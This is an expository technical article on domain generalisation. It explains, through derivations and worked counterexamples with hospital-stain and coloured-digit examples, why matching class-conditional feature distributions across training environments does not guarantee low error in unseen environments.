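# Why matching class-conditional features across training environments does not guarantee low risk on new ones

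## What is feature-conditional invariance, and what is it meant to guarantee?

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that develops predictors for data from sources absent from training. A common approach maps every input to features whose distribution within each class is the same across all the training sources, then applies a classifier to those features. This property of the features is called feature-conditional invariance, or class-conditional invariance in many papers. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a widely used approach and builds its method on a relaxed form of it.

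A network that detects tumours in images of stained tissue may be trained on labelled images from several hospitals and then used at another. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences affect the network's features. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 large networks pretrained on tissue images. Using the features alone, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier identified the medical centre with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00, about as well as it distinguished tumour from normal tissue (0.93 to 0.99). Differences between hospitals become harmful when they correlate with the diagnosis. If one hospital sends mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign, a classifier can score well in training by recognising the stain, which doesn't help it diagnose tissue from a new hospital.

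### The setting

An environment is one joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$: here, one hospital's images and diagnoses. Training supplies samples from the source environments $S_1,\dots,S_m$. The test environment $T$ appears only after training has ended. A representation $\phi$ turns an input into features $z=\phi(x)$, and a classifier $h$ turns the features into a predicted label. The risk of the pair in an environment $D$ is its expected loss there,

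$$R_D(h\circ\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(h(\phi(x)),y),$$

which is simply the share of wrong diagnoses if each error costs 1 and each correct answer 0.

Plain risk can hide a useless classifier. Where 10% of images contain a tumour, answering "healthy" every time gives an error of only 10%. The balanced error is the plain average of the error rates of the classes, whatever their frequencies:

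$$\mathrm{BER}_D(h\circ\phi)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{y}\Pr_D\big(h(z)\neq y \mid y\big).$$

For the classifier that always answers "healthy" it is 50%, the average of 0% on healthy tissue and 100% on tumours.

Comparing environments also takes a distance between distributions. The total variation distance between densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$d_{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\int|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for disjoint ones. (*On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2022) omits the factor ½ from its definition, so its distances run up to 2.) The source matching gap $\kappa$ is the largest total variation distance between any two source environments' feature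 distributions for the same class. Exact feature-conditional invariance means $\kappa=0$.

### Three invariances

The literature uses three conditions that sound alike. Each must hold for every pair of source environments $S_i,S_j$.

- Marginal invariance: $S_i(z)=S_j(z)$. The features, taken without the diagnosis, carry no trace of the hospital.
- Feature-conditional invariance: $S_i(z\mid y)=S_j(z\mid y)$ for every class $y$. Among tumour images the features carry no trace of the hospital, and the same is true among healthy ones.
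- Label-conditional invariance: $S_i(y\mid z)=S_j(y\mid z)$. A given feature value means the same chance of a tumour in every hospital.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) compares these with other notions of invariance and notes that they often contradict one another. A calculation with one binary feature shows this. Let $z=1$ when the network detects abnormal cell nuclei, and let each of two hospitals supply 1,000 images.

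| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour images (of these, with z = 1) | 500 (400) | 100 (80) |
| Healthy images (of these, with z = 1) | 500 (100) | 900 (180) |
| Probability of z = 1 given tumour | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of z = 1 given healthy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of z = 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Probability of tumour given z = 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Probability of tumour given z = 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

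Feature-conditional invariance holds exactly. Marginal and label-conditional invariance both fail, but only because tumours are five times rarer in hospital B (a later section covers what changes when the labels are balanced). Marginal invariance can also hold when feature-conditional invariance fails. Suppose hospital C has 500 tumour images, 100 with $z=1$, and 500 healthy images, 400 with $z=1$. Half of its images have $z=1$, as in hospital A, so marginal invariance holds between A and C. But $z=1$ is more common among tumour images in A and among healthy images in C, and the total variation distance between the two hospitals within each class is 0.6.

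### The training objective

Methods of this family minimise a sum of two terms. In the general form that Shui and colleagues give,

$$\min_{\phi,h}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}R_{S_i}(h\circ\phi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{INV}(\phi;S_1,\dots,S_m),$$

where INV measures how far the features are from the chosen invariance and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that counts against accuracy. The penalty cannot stand alone, since a representation that maps every image to the same point is perfectly invariant and useless.

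A feature-conditional penalty can be computed with a discriminator, a second network that predicts the environment from the features. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) trains a separate discriminator for each class, so in the running example one would predict the hospital from tumour features and another from healthy features. Training adjusts the discriminators to predict the environment better and adjusts $\phi$ to make them worse. A gradient-reversal layer does both in a single backward pass by multiplying the discriminators' gradient by −1 before it reaches $\phi$. The paper proves that, with $m$ environments, the best possible discriminator for a class has a total expected log-likelihood of $-m\log m+m\cdot\mathrm{JSD}$, where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only if the class's feature distributions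 are the same in every environment. If training $\phi$ lowers this log-likelihood to its minimum, $-m\log m$, those distributions must therefore be equal.

The alternative compares summary statistics and needs no second network. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a large comparison of such methods, describes CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. Applied to each class separately, CORAL becomes a feature-conditional penalty. Kernel methods match a richer average, the kernel mean $\mu=\mathbb{E}[k(z,\cdot)]$, where $k$ is a similarity function between feature vectors. For kernels called characteristic, equal kernel means imply equal distributions. Nguyen and colleagues use optimal transport, which penalizes how far one environment's features for a class must move to match another's.

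A penalty of zero often does not imply $\kappa=0$. Suppose that, among tumour images, $z$ is −1 or +1 with probability ½ each in one hospital, while in another it is −2, 0 or +2 with probabilities ⅛, ¾ and ⅛. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so a penalty on means and covariances is exactly zero. Yet they have no values in common, so their total variation distance is 1. A logistic-regression discriminator on $z$ also fails to detect the difference. With equal means and equally many images from each hospital, its best weight is zero and it outputs ½ for every image. A discriminator that could treat each value separately would identify the hospital every time. The theorem on the ideal contest assumes this unrestricted discriminator and exact knowledge of the distributions. In practice, the discriminator is a network of limited size trained on a finite sample, so it may perform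 at chance level because it is weak, even when the distributions differ.

### From a known target to an unseen one

Feature matching began with an easier problem. In domain adaptation the target is known: the developer has labelled data from a source and unlabelled inputs from the very environment where the model will run. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, matched the marginal feature distributions of source and target with a discriminator. They relied on an earlier theorem of Ben-David and colleagues which, leaving out terms for finite samples, says

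$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)+\beta.$$

Here $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well classifiers from a class $\mathcal H$ can tell source inputs from target inputs, and $\beta$ is at least the smallest combined source and target risk that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ attains. A discriminator with error rate $e$ gives the estimate $2(1-2e)$ for $d_{\mathcal H}$, which is 0 at chance and 2 for perfect separation. The estimate requires target images, which the developer has in adaptation.

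Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, had already extended marginal matching to unsampled environments. Their motivating example was sorting blood cells, with each patient an environment, where a clinic may not have time to adapt to every new patient. They matched kernel means across the training patients only. To connect these patients with future ones, they assumed that all environments come from a common distribution over environments, and that $P(Y\mid X)$, the chance of a label given the input, is stable or varies smoothly with $P(X)$. The problem changed more than the method did, because adaptation measures and reduces a distance to $T$, whereas generalisation reduces distances among the sources without measuring the distance to $T$.

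The assumption about $P(Y\mid X)$ led to the class-conditional version. Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, argued that it is plausible when the input causes the label and doubtful when the label causes the input. Images usually fall in the doubtful group: a tumour changes how tissue looks, and the look of the tissue does not produce the tumour. By Bayes' rule,

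$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)},$$

so a new stain that alters $P(x\mid y)$ will generally alter $P(y\mid x)$ as well. Their own example is face recognition, with each camera viewpoint as an environment. Work on adaptation had tried to match class-conditional distributions since 2013, but without target labels it had to go through the marginals under assumptions that no one could test. In domain generalisation every source has labels, and the matching can be direct.

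Their method looks for a linear map of kernel features that makes the scatter

$$\sum_{y}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\mu_{i,y}-\bar\mu_y\big\|^2$$

small, where $\mu_{i,y}$ is the kernel mean of class $y$ in environment $i$ and $\bar\mu_y$ is its average over environments. A second term compares the marginals after giving every class equal weight, because a class with few examples makes the class-wise estimate unreliable. (With that weighting, hospital B's probability of $z=1$ in the table rises from 0.26 to 0.50 and agrees with hospital A's.) Further terms keep different classes apart and each class compact. On each of two collections of object photographs the method had the best accuracy in nine of ten divisions into source and target environments, in one case 65.7% against 58.6% for the runner-up. All the competitors were shallow methods working on features from an already trained network,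 so the comparison supports class-wise matching over marginal matching in that setting and not much beyond it.

What Li and colleagues promise is conditional. If class frequencies are the same in training and test, a class-conditionally invariant representation makes the joint distribution of features and labels the same too, and source performance then carries over. But the invariance they suppose at this point is

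$$S_i(z\mid y)=S_j(z\mid y)=T(z\mid y),$$

and the adversarial paper writes the same chain. Training can enforce the equality between $S_i$ and $S_j$. The equality with $T$ enters as a supposition, and nothing in the objective acts on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are more candid about the whole field, whose algorithms build in the invariances of the training data "in hopes that such invariances also hold in novel test domains".

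Some evidence supports this hope. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pathology network to reduce its sensitivity to scanners and stains, then examined its features on images from five Dutch medical centres not used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the clusters of features had an agreement score of 0.46 with the medical centre and 0.00 with the presence of metastasis, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Afterwards, the scores were 0.01 and 0.67. So insensitivity learned on images from some hospitals can carry over to others, at least as measured by how the features cluster.

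Among the sources themselves, invariance does give a guarantee. The error rate on a class is the probability of an event in feature space, so for a fixed classifier it differs by at most $\kappa$ between any two sources, and therefore

$$|\mathrm{BER}_{S_i}(h\circ\phi)-\mathrm{BER}_{S_j}(h\circ\phi)|\le\kappa.$$

Users want the same assurance with $T$ in place of $S_j$. Stated exactly, the hoped-for guarantee is that for every tolerance $\eta>0$ there are thresholds $\delta>0$ and $\kappa_0>0$ such that, for any unseen environment $T$ of the same task,

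$$\mathrm{BER}_{S_i}(h\circ\phi)\le\delta\ \text{for all } i\quad\text{and}\quad\kappa\le\kappa_0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathrm{BER}_T(h\circ\phi)\le\eta.$$

Feature-conditional invariance is meant to guarantee that low source risk and a small source matching gap $\kappa$ imply low risk in an unseen environment $T$. This is attractive because both source quantities can be estimated from training data. But neither depends on $T$, and the implication fails even when source error and $\kappa$ are both exactly zero.

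## How can exact invariance and zero training error go with high test error?

Between two sources, the source matching gap $\kappa$ limits how much the error on a class can differ. The same calculation works for the test environment, but with another distance. Let the loss $\ell$ lie between 0 and 1, use its average in place of the error rate, and compare $T$ with any source $S_i$:

$$\mathrm{BER}_T-\mathrm{BER}_{S_i}=\frac1{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_y\int \ell(h(z),y)\,\big[T(z\mid y)-S_i(z\mid y)\big]\,dz$$

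$$\le\frac1{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_y\int \max\{0,\;T(z\mid y)-S_i(z\mid y)\}\,dz=\frac1{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_y d_{TV}\big(T(z\mid y),S_i(z\mid y)\big).$$

The inequality holds because the integral is largest when the loss is 1 wherever $T$ has higher density than $S_i$ and 0 elsewhere. The last equality holds because both densities integrate to 1, so the excess of $T$ over $S_i$ is half their total absolute difference. Swapping $T$ and $S_i$ gives the same bound in the other direction. The right-hand side is the test mismatch, averaged over the classes. Shui and colleagues use this step, class by class, to prove their bound on test risk in terms of $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$. A later section examines that bound.

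This limit can't be improved without knowing more about $h$, because a classifier that errs on each class exactly where $T$ has the higher density reaches it. How high the test error can be therefore depends on the test mismatch, which the training penalty doesn't include. When the penalty brings $\kappa$ to zero, $T$ is equally far from every source, and that common distance can be anything from 0 to 1.

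An experiment in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* shows that the two distances need not fall together. On a collection of object images in several styles, the researchers raised the weight of a class-conditional penalty in steps from 0 to 10. The discrepancy between the sources fell steadily, and a probe predicting the source from the features of a given class ended near chance. Accuracy on the unseen style peaked at a moderate weight and then collapsed. The researchers attribute this to a very strong penalty removing label information along with style information, so source accuracy may have fallen as well. In the constructed cases below, by contrast, source error is zero or as low as the data allow, and test error is still high.

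Exact invariance can follow from zero training error. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on any source, and its predicted label is used as the feature. In every source hospital, this feature equals "tumour" with probability 1 among tumour images and "healthy" with probability 1 among healthy images, so $\kappa=0$. Similarly, any network with zero source error has exactly invariant features if its last feature layer maps each class to a single point, so requiring invariance of such a network adds no constraint beyond zero source error.

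Zero source error alone asks for very little, as Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed with two binary inputs. The label equals a stable feature $x_{\rm inv}$. A spurious feature $x_{\rm spu}$ agrees with it more than half the time, to a degree that varies by environment. Consider classifiers that answer 1 when

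$$w_{\rm inv}x_{\rm inv}+w_{\rm spu}x_{\rm spu}-\tfrac12(w_{\rm inv}+w_{\rm spu})\ge 0.$$

Every choice of weights with $w_{\rm inv}>|w_{\rm spu}|$ has zero error in every source. For example, with $w_{\rm inv}=1$ and $w_{\rm spu}=½$, the left-hand side is −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) ($x_{\rm inv}$ first), so the classifier gets all four right. In a new environment where $x_{\rm spu}$ is always 2, the left-hand side for class 0 is $0+1-0.75=0.25$, so the classifier assigns every input to class 1 and has a balanced error of 50%. Weights of 1 and 0 would make no mistakes there, but nothing in the source data favors them.

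### Where no source has data

An argument also from Ahuja and colleagues shows that some assumption about $T$ is unavoidable. Any binary classifier $f$ that a method produces has 100% error in an environment whose labels follow $1-f$. Such an environment could fairly be called a different task, but the difficulty remains even when the rule that assigns labels to inputs never changes.

Let $U$ be a set of inputs that has probability zero in every source. It might contain all images with a tint that only the new hospital's scanner produces. Replace $\phi$ by another map $\phi'$ that agrees with it outside $U$ and does anything at all inside. Then, for every source and every class,

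$$R_{S_i}(h\circ\phi')=R_{S_i}(h\circ\phi),\qquad \phi'(x)\ \text{and}\ \phi(x)\ \text{have the same distribution given } y .$$

The first term of the training objective and the invariance penalty stay the same, whatever the penalty's weight $\lambda$, but test error can change. One version of $\phi'$ sends each image in $U$ to a feature value typical of its true class, so the classifier gets them all right. Another sends each image to a value typical of the other class, so the classifier gets them all wrong. The two versions differ in test error by $T(U)$, the share of test images in $U$. If every test image has the new tint, one version has 0% test error and the other has 100%.

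Ordinary learning also has to extend a function from a finite sample to new inputs, but a developer can detect a bad extension in validation because the held-out images follow the same distribution as the future ones. In this setting, held-out images from the source hospitals never fall in $U$, so no number of them can distinguish a good $\phi'$ from a bad one.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, call this distribution memorisation and show how little freedom it needs. They begin with an ideal representation $\phi^*$ and a linear classifier $f^*$ that makes no errors anywhere, with labels −1 and +1. They then append a single bit $v(x)$, which is 0 on inputs from the sources and 1 on inputs from the test environment, and use

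$$f(\phi(x))=f^*(\phi^*(x))+2v(x).$$

The extra bit is constant across the source environments, so it affects neither accuracy nor invariance there. It adds 2 to every score in the test environment, turning scores of −1 and +1 into +1 and +3. The classifier therefore always predicts +1, which is wrong half the time if the classes are equally frequent.

A trained network will not necessarily pick a bad extension. Its architecture, initial weights and optimiser bias it towards some functions over others, and networks often do well on inputs unlike any in training. Those biases explain this success, because the invariance objective does not distinguish between the possible extensions. It also matters which aspects of the input are new, since nearly every photograph is new pixel by pixel. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a guarantee for cases where training and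 test data approximately overlap on the coordinates, or the subspace, that the learned predictor and the true rule depend on, even if the data behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Under that condition, an unfamiliar tint does no harm if neither the predictor nor the diagnosis depends on tint. Matching the training environments with each other does not help satisfy the condition.

Real sources may have sparse regions rather than empty ones, and the argument then weakens gradually. If each source puts at most a share $\eta$ of each class in $U$, changing $\phi$ there raises the source error by at most $\eta$ and $\kappa$ by at most $2\eta$. If the region holds one source image in 10,000, these changes are far too small to affect training noticeably, even if it holds most of the test images. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a result of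 this kind for a penalty aimed at label-conditional invariance. Their features follow Gaussian distributions, which have some density everywhere. They constructed a predictor that almost coincides with the ideal one on the training distribution and comes close to the best possible value of the penalised objective. In environments far from the training ones, it behaves on nearly all inputs like a network trained with no penalty, and its accuracy is almost zero if the spurious correlations are reversed there.

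Even good coverage of the input space doesn't guarantee low test error if labels can change. In another construction, Wu and colleagues spread points over a square centred on the origin. With their small constant set to 0.01, each of two sources has 49% of its points in the upper right quadrant, all of class 1, and 49% in the lower left, all of class 0. The other two quadrants hold 1% each, with labels in a chessboard pattern that the second source reverses. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are each exactly invariant given the class, and the sign of either one predicts the label with an error of 1%. In the test environment, most points lie in the lower right, with class 1, or the upper left, with class 0. Predicting from the horizontal coordinate still gives an error of 1%, but using the vertical one now gives 99%. Swapping the two coordinates leaves both sources unchanged, so the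 training data provide no basis for choosing the horizontal one.

### Compensating shifts

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, designed a case in which invariance points to the wrong feature although a perfect one is available. There are two inputs,

$$x_1=x_c+a,\qquad x_2=a,$$

and the label is 1 exactly when $x_c\ge 0$. The stable feature $x_c$ is not observed directly, and $a$ is a constant that depends on the environment. In the hospital setting, $x_c$ could be the true darkness of the cell nuclei relative to a cut-off, and $a$ the strength of the hospital's stain. Then $x_1$ is the measured darkness of the nuclei and $x_2$ that of the blank background. All distributions in the table are uniform on the stated range.

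| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift $a$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_c$ in class 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_c$ in class 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| $x_1$ in class 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_1$ in class 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

The feature $\phi(x)=x_1$ has the same distribution within each class in both sources, so $\kappa=0$. A threshold at 1.5, halfway between the classes, makes no training errors. In the test environment, every input of class 0 has $x_1$ below 0, so the classifier gets all of them right. For inputs of class 1, $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 2, and only the quarter of them above 1.5 pass the threshold. With equally frequent classes, the accuracy is $(100+25)/2=62.5\%$, as the paper states.

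Of the 37.5% error, 25 percentage points come from the feature and 12.5 from the choice of threshold. Any threshold $t$ between 1 and 2 has zero training error. In the test environment it misclassifies a share $t/2$ of class 1, which gives a balanced error of $t/4$, between 25% and 50%. Other classifiers on $x_1$ with zero training error can't go below 25% either, because they must output 0 everywhere from −1 to 1, where half of class 1 lies in the test environment. Zero training error does not constrain their output between 1 and 2 or below −1. The worst choice there also misclassifies the rest of class 1 and half of class 0, for a balanced error of 75%. This equals the upper limit from the inequality, which is the average of the two classes' distances between source and test distributions. Class 1 has no overlap, a distance of 1, and class 0 overlaps by half, a distance of 0.5, so the average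 is 0.75.

Subtracting the background gives the feature $x_1-x_2=x_c$. A threshold at 0 on this feature makes no errors in any of the three environments. But in class 1 the feature ranges from 1 to 3 in one source and from 0 to 2 in the other, and class 0 shows the same shift. The total variation distance between the sources is 0.5 for each class, so $\kappa=0.5$. The penalty is therefore higher for this feature than for the flawed one, where it is zero.

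The invariance of $x_1$ arises because two differences cancel. The stain in source 2 is one unit stronger, and the nuclei there happen to be one unit lighter in both classes. For the cancellation to continue at another stain strength $a$, the values of $x_c$ would have to run from $2-a$ to $4-a$ in class 1 and from $-1-a$ to $1-a$ in class 0. The labelling rule allows only values of at least 0 in class 1 and only negative values in class 0, apart from the endpoint. Both requirements can hold only for $a$ between 1 and 2. At any other strength $x_1$ must lose its invariance, whatever tissue the hospital receives. (If $x_c$ had the same distribution within each class in both sources, the cancellation could not occur at all; a later section takes up that condition.)

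The example still fails when the gap between the classes is wider. In a variant that Mahajan and colleagues give in their appendix, $x_c$ lies further from 0 in both classes, and the shifts grow to match. If $x_c$ moves out by 2 units and $a$ is 3 in one source and 4 in the other, $x_1$ runs from 6 to 8 in class 1 and from −1 to 1 in class 0 in both sources, so the halfway threshold is 3.5. In the test environment, $x_c$ also moves out by 2 units but $a=0$, so class 1 lies between 2 and 4. Only a quarter of that class passes the threshold, and accuracy is again 62.5%. This time the feature itself forces no errors, since a threshold of 1.5 would classify all three environments correctly. Both 1.5 and 3.5 give zero training error, but a method that puts the boundary in the middle of the gap chooses 3.5.

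### Over-matching

The example of Shui and colleagues concerns the shape of the representation $\phi$. Inputs are single numbers, from 0 to 2 in the first source and from 3 to 5 in the second, and $\phi$ maps both intervals onto the range from 0 to 2. It leaves the first source's inputs unchanged, subtracts 2 from inputs between 3 and 4 inclusive, and replaces each $x$ above 4, up to 5, with $5-x$.

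The classifier predicts "+" when $z<1$ and "−" when $z>1$. It is correct on both sources only if the first has "+" on [0, 1] and "−" on [1, 2], and the second has "−" on [3, 4] and "+" on [4, 5]. Let each class be uniform on its interval. Then in both sources the features of class "+" are uniform on [0, 1] and those of class "−" are uniform on [1, 2], so invariance is exact and the training error is zero.

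The test environment is a copy of the second source, shifted slightly so that the total variation distance between the two is $\epsilon$ within each class. The paper gives the resulting test error as $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.1$ and the shift is to the left, class "−" occupies [2.9, 3.9] and class "+" occupies [3.9, 4.9].

| Test inputs | True class | Feature $z$ | Answer | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
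| 2.9 to 3 | − | 0.9 to 1, if $x-2$ continues below 3 | +, wrong | 10% |
| 3 to 3.9 | − | 1 to 1.9 | −, right | 90% |
| 3.9 to 4 | + | 1.9 to 2 | −, wrong | 10% |
| 4 to 4.9 | + | 0.1 to 1 | +, right | 90% |

Each class has an error rate of 10%, so the balanced error is indeed $\epsilon$. The result depends on two choices that the definition of $\phi$ leaves open. One is the direction of the displacement. If the copy moves to the right, inputs of class "−" between 4 and 4.1 get the wrong answer, but inputs of class "+" between 5 and 5.1 get the right one if $5-x$ continues above 5, and the balanced error is only 5%. The other is the value of $\phi$ just below 3, where no source has data. (The calculation uses the distance with the factor ½. Under the paper's own definition, without it, the same displacement would count as 0.2, and the error would be half of $\epsilon$.)

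Half of the 10% has nothing to do with the representation. Points between 3.9 and 4 belong to class "−" in the second source and to class "+" in the test environment. Every predictor with zero source error is wrong on them, whatever features it uses, and this alone costs 5 points of balanced error. The remaining 5 points come from the inputs between 2.9 and 3, and another map avoids them. Let

$$\psi(x)=\min(x,\,5-x),$$

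which folds the line once, at 2.5. On [0, 2] it agrees with $\phi$. On [3, 5] it equals $5-x$, which sends class "−" to [1, 2] and class "+" to [0, 1]. The feature distributions are the same as before, $\kappa$ is zero and so is the training error. But inputs between 2.9 and 3 now go to values between 2 and 2.1, where the classifier correctly answers "−". The test error is 5%, the lowest that any predictor with zero source error can reach.

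The map $\psi$ is continuous, whereas $\phi$ jumps from 2 to 1 at $x=4$. Shui and colleagues call maps like theirs over-matched, meaning that they align the sources in a needlessly complicated way, and propose adding a preference for smooth maps to the objective. Their example shows only mild harm, because the error never exceeds the size of the displacement. They expect much greater harm in high-dimensional data with large networks. The redefinition argument partly supports this expectation, because a large region without source data and a network flexible enough to fit arbitrary values there are sufficient for a large change in test error.

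### A coincidence shared by the sources

In the two previous cases, the failure came from inputs or shifts that the sources did not contain. It can also come from a feature whose two values both appear in the sources. Researchers often test for this with coloured handwritten digits, using a set-up that Wu and colleagues describe. Digits from 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the preliminary label 1. A random quarter of these labels are then flipped, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time. Each image also gets one of two colours, which matches the final label except in a share $q$ of images. This share is 0.1 in one source, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

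With those values, colour isn't quite invariant, because it matches the label with probability 0.9 in one source and 0.8 in the other. So $\kappa=0.1$ and the penalty is positive. If $q=0.1$ in both sources instead, colour's distribution given the class is exactly the same in both, and $\kappa=0$. A classifier that predicts from colour alone is then right 90% of the time in each source but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Within each class, the test mismatch is $|0.9-0.1|=0.8$, which equals the 80-point drop in accuracy.

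The shape of the digit is also invariant, with an accuracy of 75% in all three environments. The penalty is zero for both features, so the combined objective selects the one with the lower source error. This is colour, the feature that fails at test time, with an error of 10% against 25% for shape. Giving the classifier both features doesn't help. When shape and colour disagree in a source with $q=0.1$, the label that matches the colour has weight $0.25\times0.9=0.225$, and the label that matches the shape has weight $0.75\times0.1=0.075$. The colour is right in three out of four of these cases, so the most accurate classifier always follows it.

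The source error here is 10%, the lowest these two features permit. If the colour instead matches the label in every source image ($q=0$ in both source environments), then $\kappa=0$ and the training error is zero, but the error in the test environment is 90%.

A common cause can make two training sources agree exactly. Suppose two hospitals follow the same protocol and send suspicious samples to a newer scanner, so that 90% of tumour images and 10% of healthy ones have its slight tint. Tint then has the same distribution given the diagnosis at both hospitals, but at a third hospital with the opposite routine, it indicates healthy tissue. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) make the general point that features that are invariant across environments need not be causally effective for prediction. They propose judging a representation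 by whether it is necessary and sufficient for the prediction under a shift. Another remedy is to add a training source with different proportions, which would make the penalty for tint positive (a later section discusses how many sources this takes).

### Folding one environment onto another

Conditioning on the class does prevent one kind of failure, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed for marginal matching. The source is uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −½. The target is uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2. In the original inputs the task is easy: answering 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right in both environments. Now apply

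$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\le 0\\ x-1 & x>0.\end{cases}$$

Both environments become uniform on [0, 1], so marginal invariance is perfect, and it holds between the source and the target itself. But label 1 now belongs to $z>½$ in the source and to $z<½$ in the target. For every value of $z$ the two environments have opposite labels, and any answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Averaging over $z$ gives, for every classifier $h$,

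$$R_S(h\circ g)+R_T(h\circ g)=1 .$$

A classifier that makes no errors on source inputs is wrong on every target input. Differences in label frequency do not cause this, because exactly half of the inputs in each environment have label 1.

The theorem that Ganin and colleagues relied on still holds here, but it no longer gives a useful bound. Its term $\beta$, the smallest combined error that one classifier can reach on source and target, is 0 for the original inputs and 1 after the fold. With zero source error and zero distance, the upper bound on target error is therefore 1. An adaptation method without target labels can't detect the increase in $\beta$.

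With labels from both environments, we can see that $g$ makes class 1 uniform on [½, 1] in the source and on [0, ½] in the target. These distributions are disjoint, as they are for class 0, so the class-wise distance is 1, the largest possible. A class-conditional penalty that detects this difference would therefore rule out $g$, but it would allow a fold that reverses the target, $g'(x)=x+1$ for $x\le0$ and $g'(x)=2-x$ for $x>0$. Under $g'$, class 1 is uniform on [½, 1] in both environments, and a threshold at ½ makes no errors in either.

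Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, reached the same conclusion about marginal matching with an example in which a learner chooses between two given features. Points lie in a square centred on the origin and have label 1 in the upper half. The source fills the upper left and lower right quadrants, and the target fills the other two. The horizontal and vertical coordinates each have the same distribution in both environments, and each classifies the source without error, since "left" and "up" coincide there. On the target, the vertical coordinate is always right and the horizontal one always wrong. A learner with only source labels and unlabelled target inputs cannot tell which coordinate to use. With target labels it could, because class 1 lies on the left in the source and on the right in the target, so the horizontal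 coordinate has a class-wise distance of 1, while the vertical one has a distance of 0.

This repair works only between environments whose labels are available in training. Suppose both of Zhao and colleagues' environments are labelled sources, with the corrected fold $g'$, and a third environment appears after training, with inputs in [3, 4] and label 1 above 3.5. The sources don't constrain $g'$ on that interval. If the network extends it as $x-3$, inputs above 3.5 map above ½ and the test error is 0%, but if it extends it as $4-x$, they map below ½ and the test error is 100%.

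## What does balancing the labels change?

In the first example, marginal and label-conditional invariance fail between hospitals A and B only because tumours are rarer in B. With equal class frequencies, both would follow from feature-conditional invariance by Bayes' rule. Let $p(z\mid y)$ be the feature distribution that all sources share for class $y$, and let $\pi_y$ be the frequency of that class in all of them. Then, for every source $S_i$,

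$$S_i(z)=\sum_{y}\pi_y\,p(z\mid y),\qquad S_i(y\mid z)=\frac{\pi_y\,p(z\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{y'}\,p(z\mid y')}.$$

Neither expression depends on $i$, so both invariances hold. The label frequencies must be equal across sources, but they need not be uniform across labels. The argument works equally well whether every hospital has 10% tumours or 50%.

Shui and colleagues extend this to sources that match only approximately. Their Lemma 1 assumes that every class has frequency $1/|\mathcal Y|$ in every source and that the class-wise distances are at most $\kappa$. Then, for any two sources and any class $y$,

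$$\int_{\Omega^\star}|S_i(y\mid z)-S_j(y\mid z)|\,dz\le C^+\kappa,\qquad \int_{\Omega^\star}|S_i(z)-S_j(z)|\,dz\le\kappa,$$

$$C^+=C_1(1+|\mathcal Y|),\qquad C_1=\frac{1}{\inf_{z\in\Omega^\star}\sum_y S_j(z\mid y)},$$

where $\Omega^\star$ is the set of feature values that can occur in both sources. (The lemma has expectations on the left, which the proof treats as plain integrals. With the factor ½ in the total variation distance, both upper limits double.)

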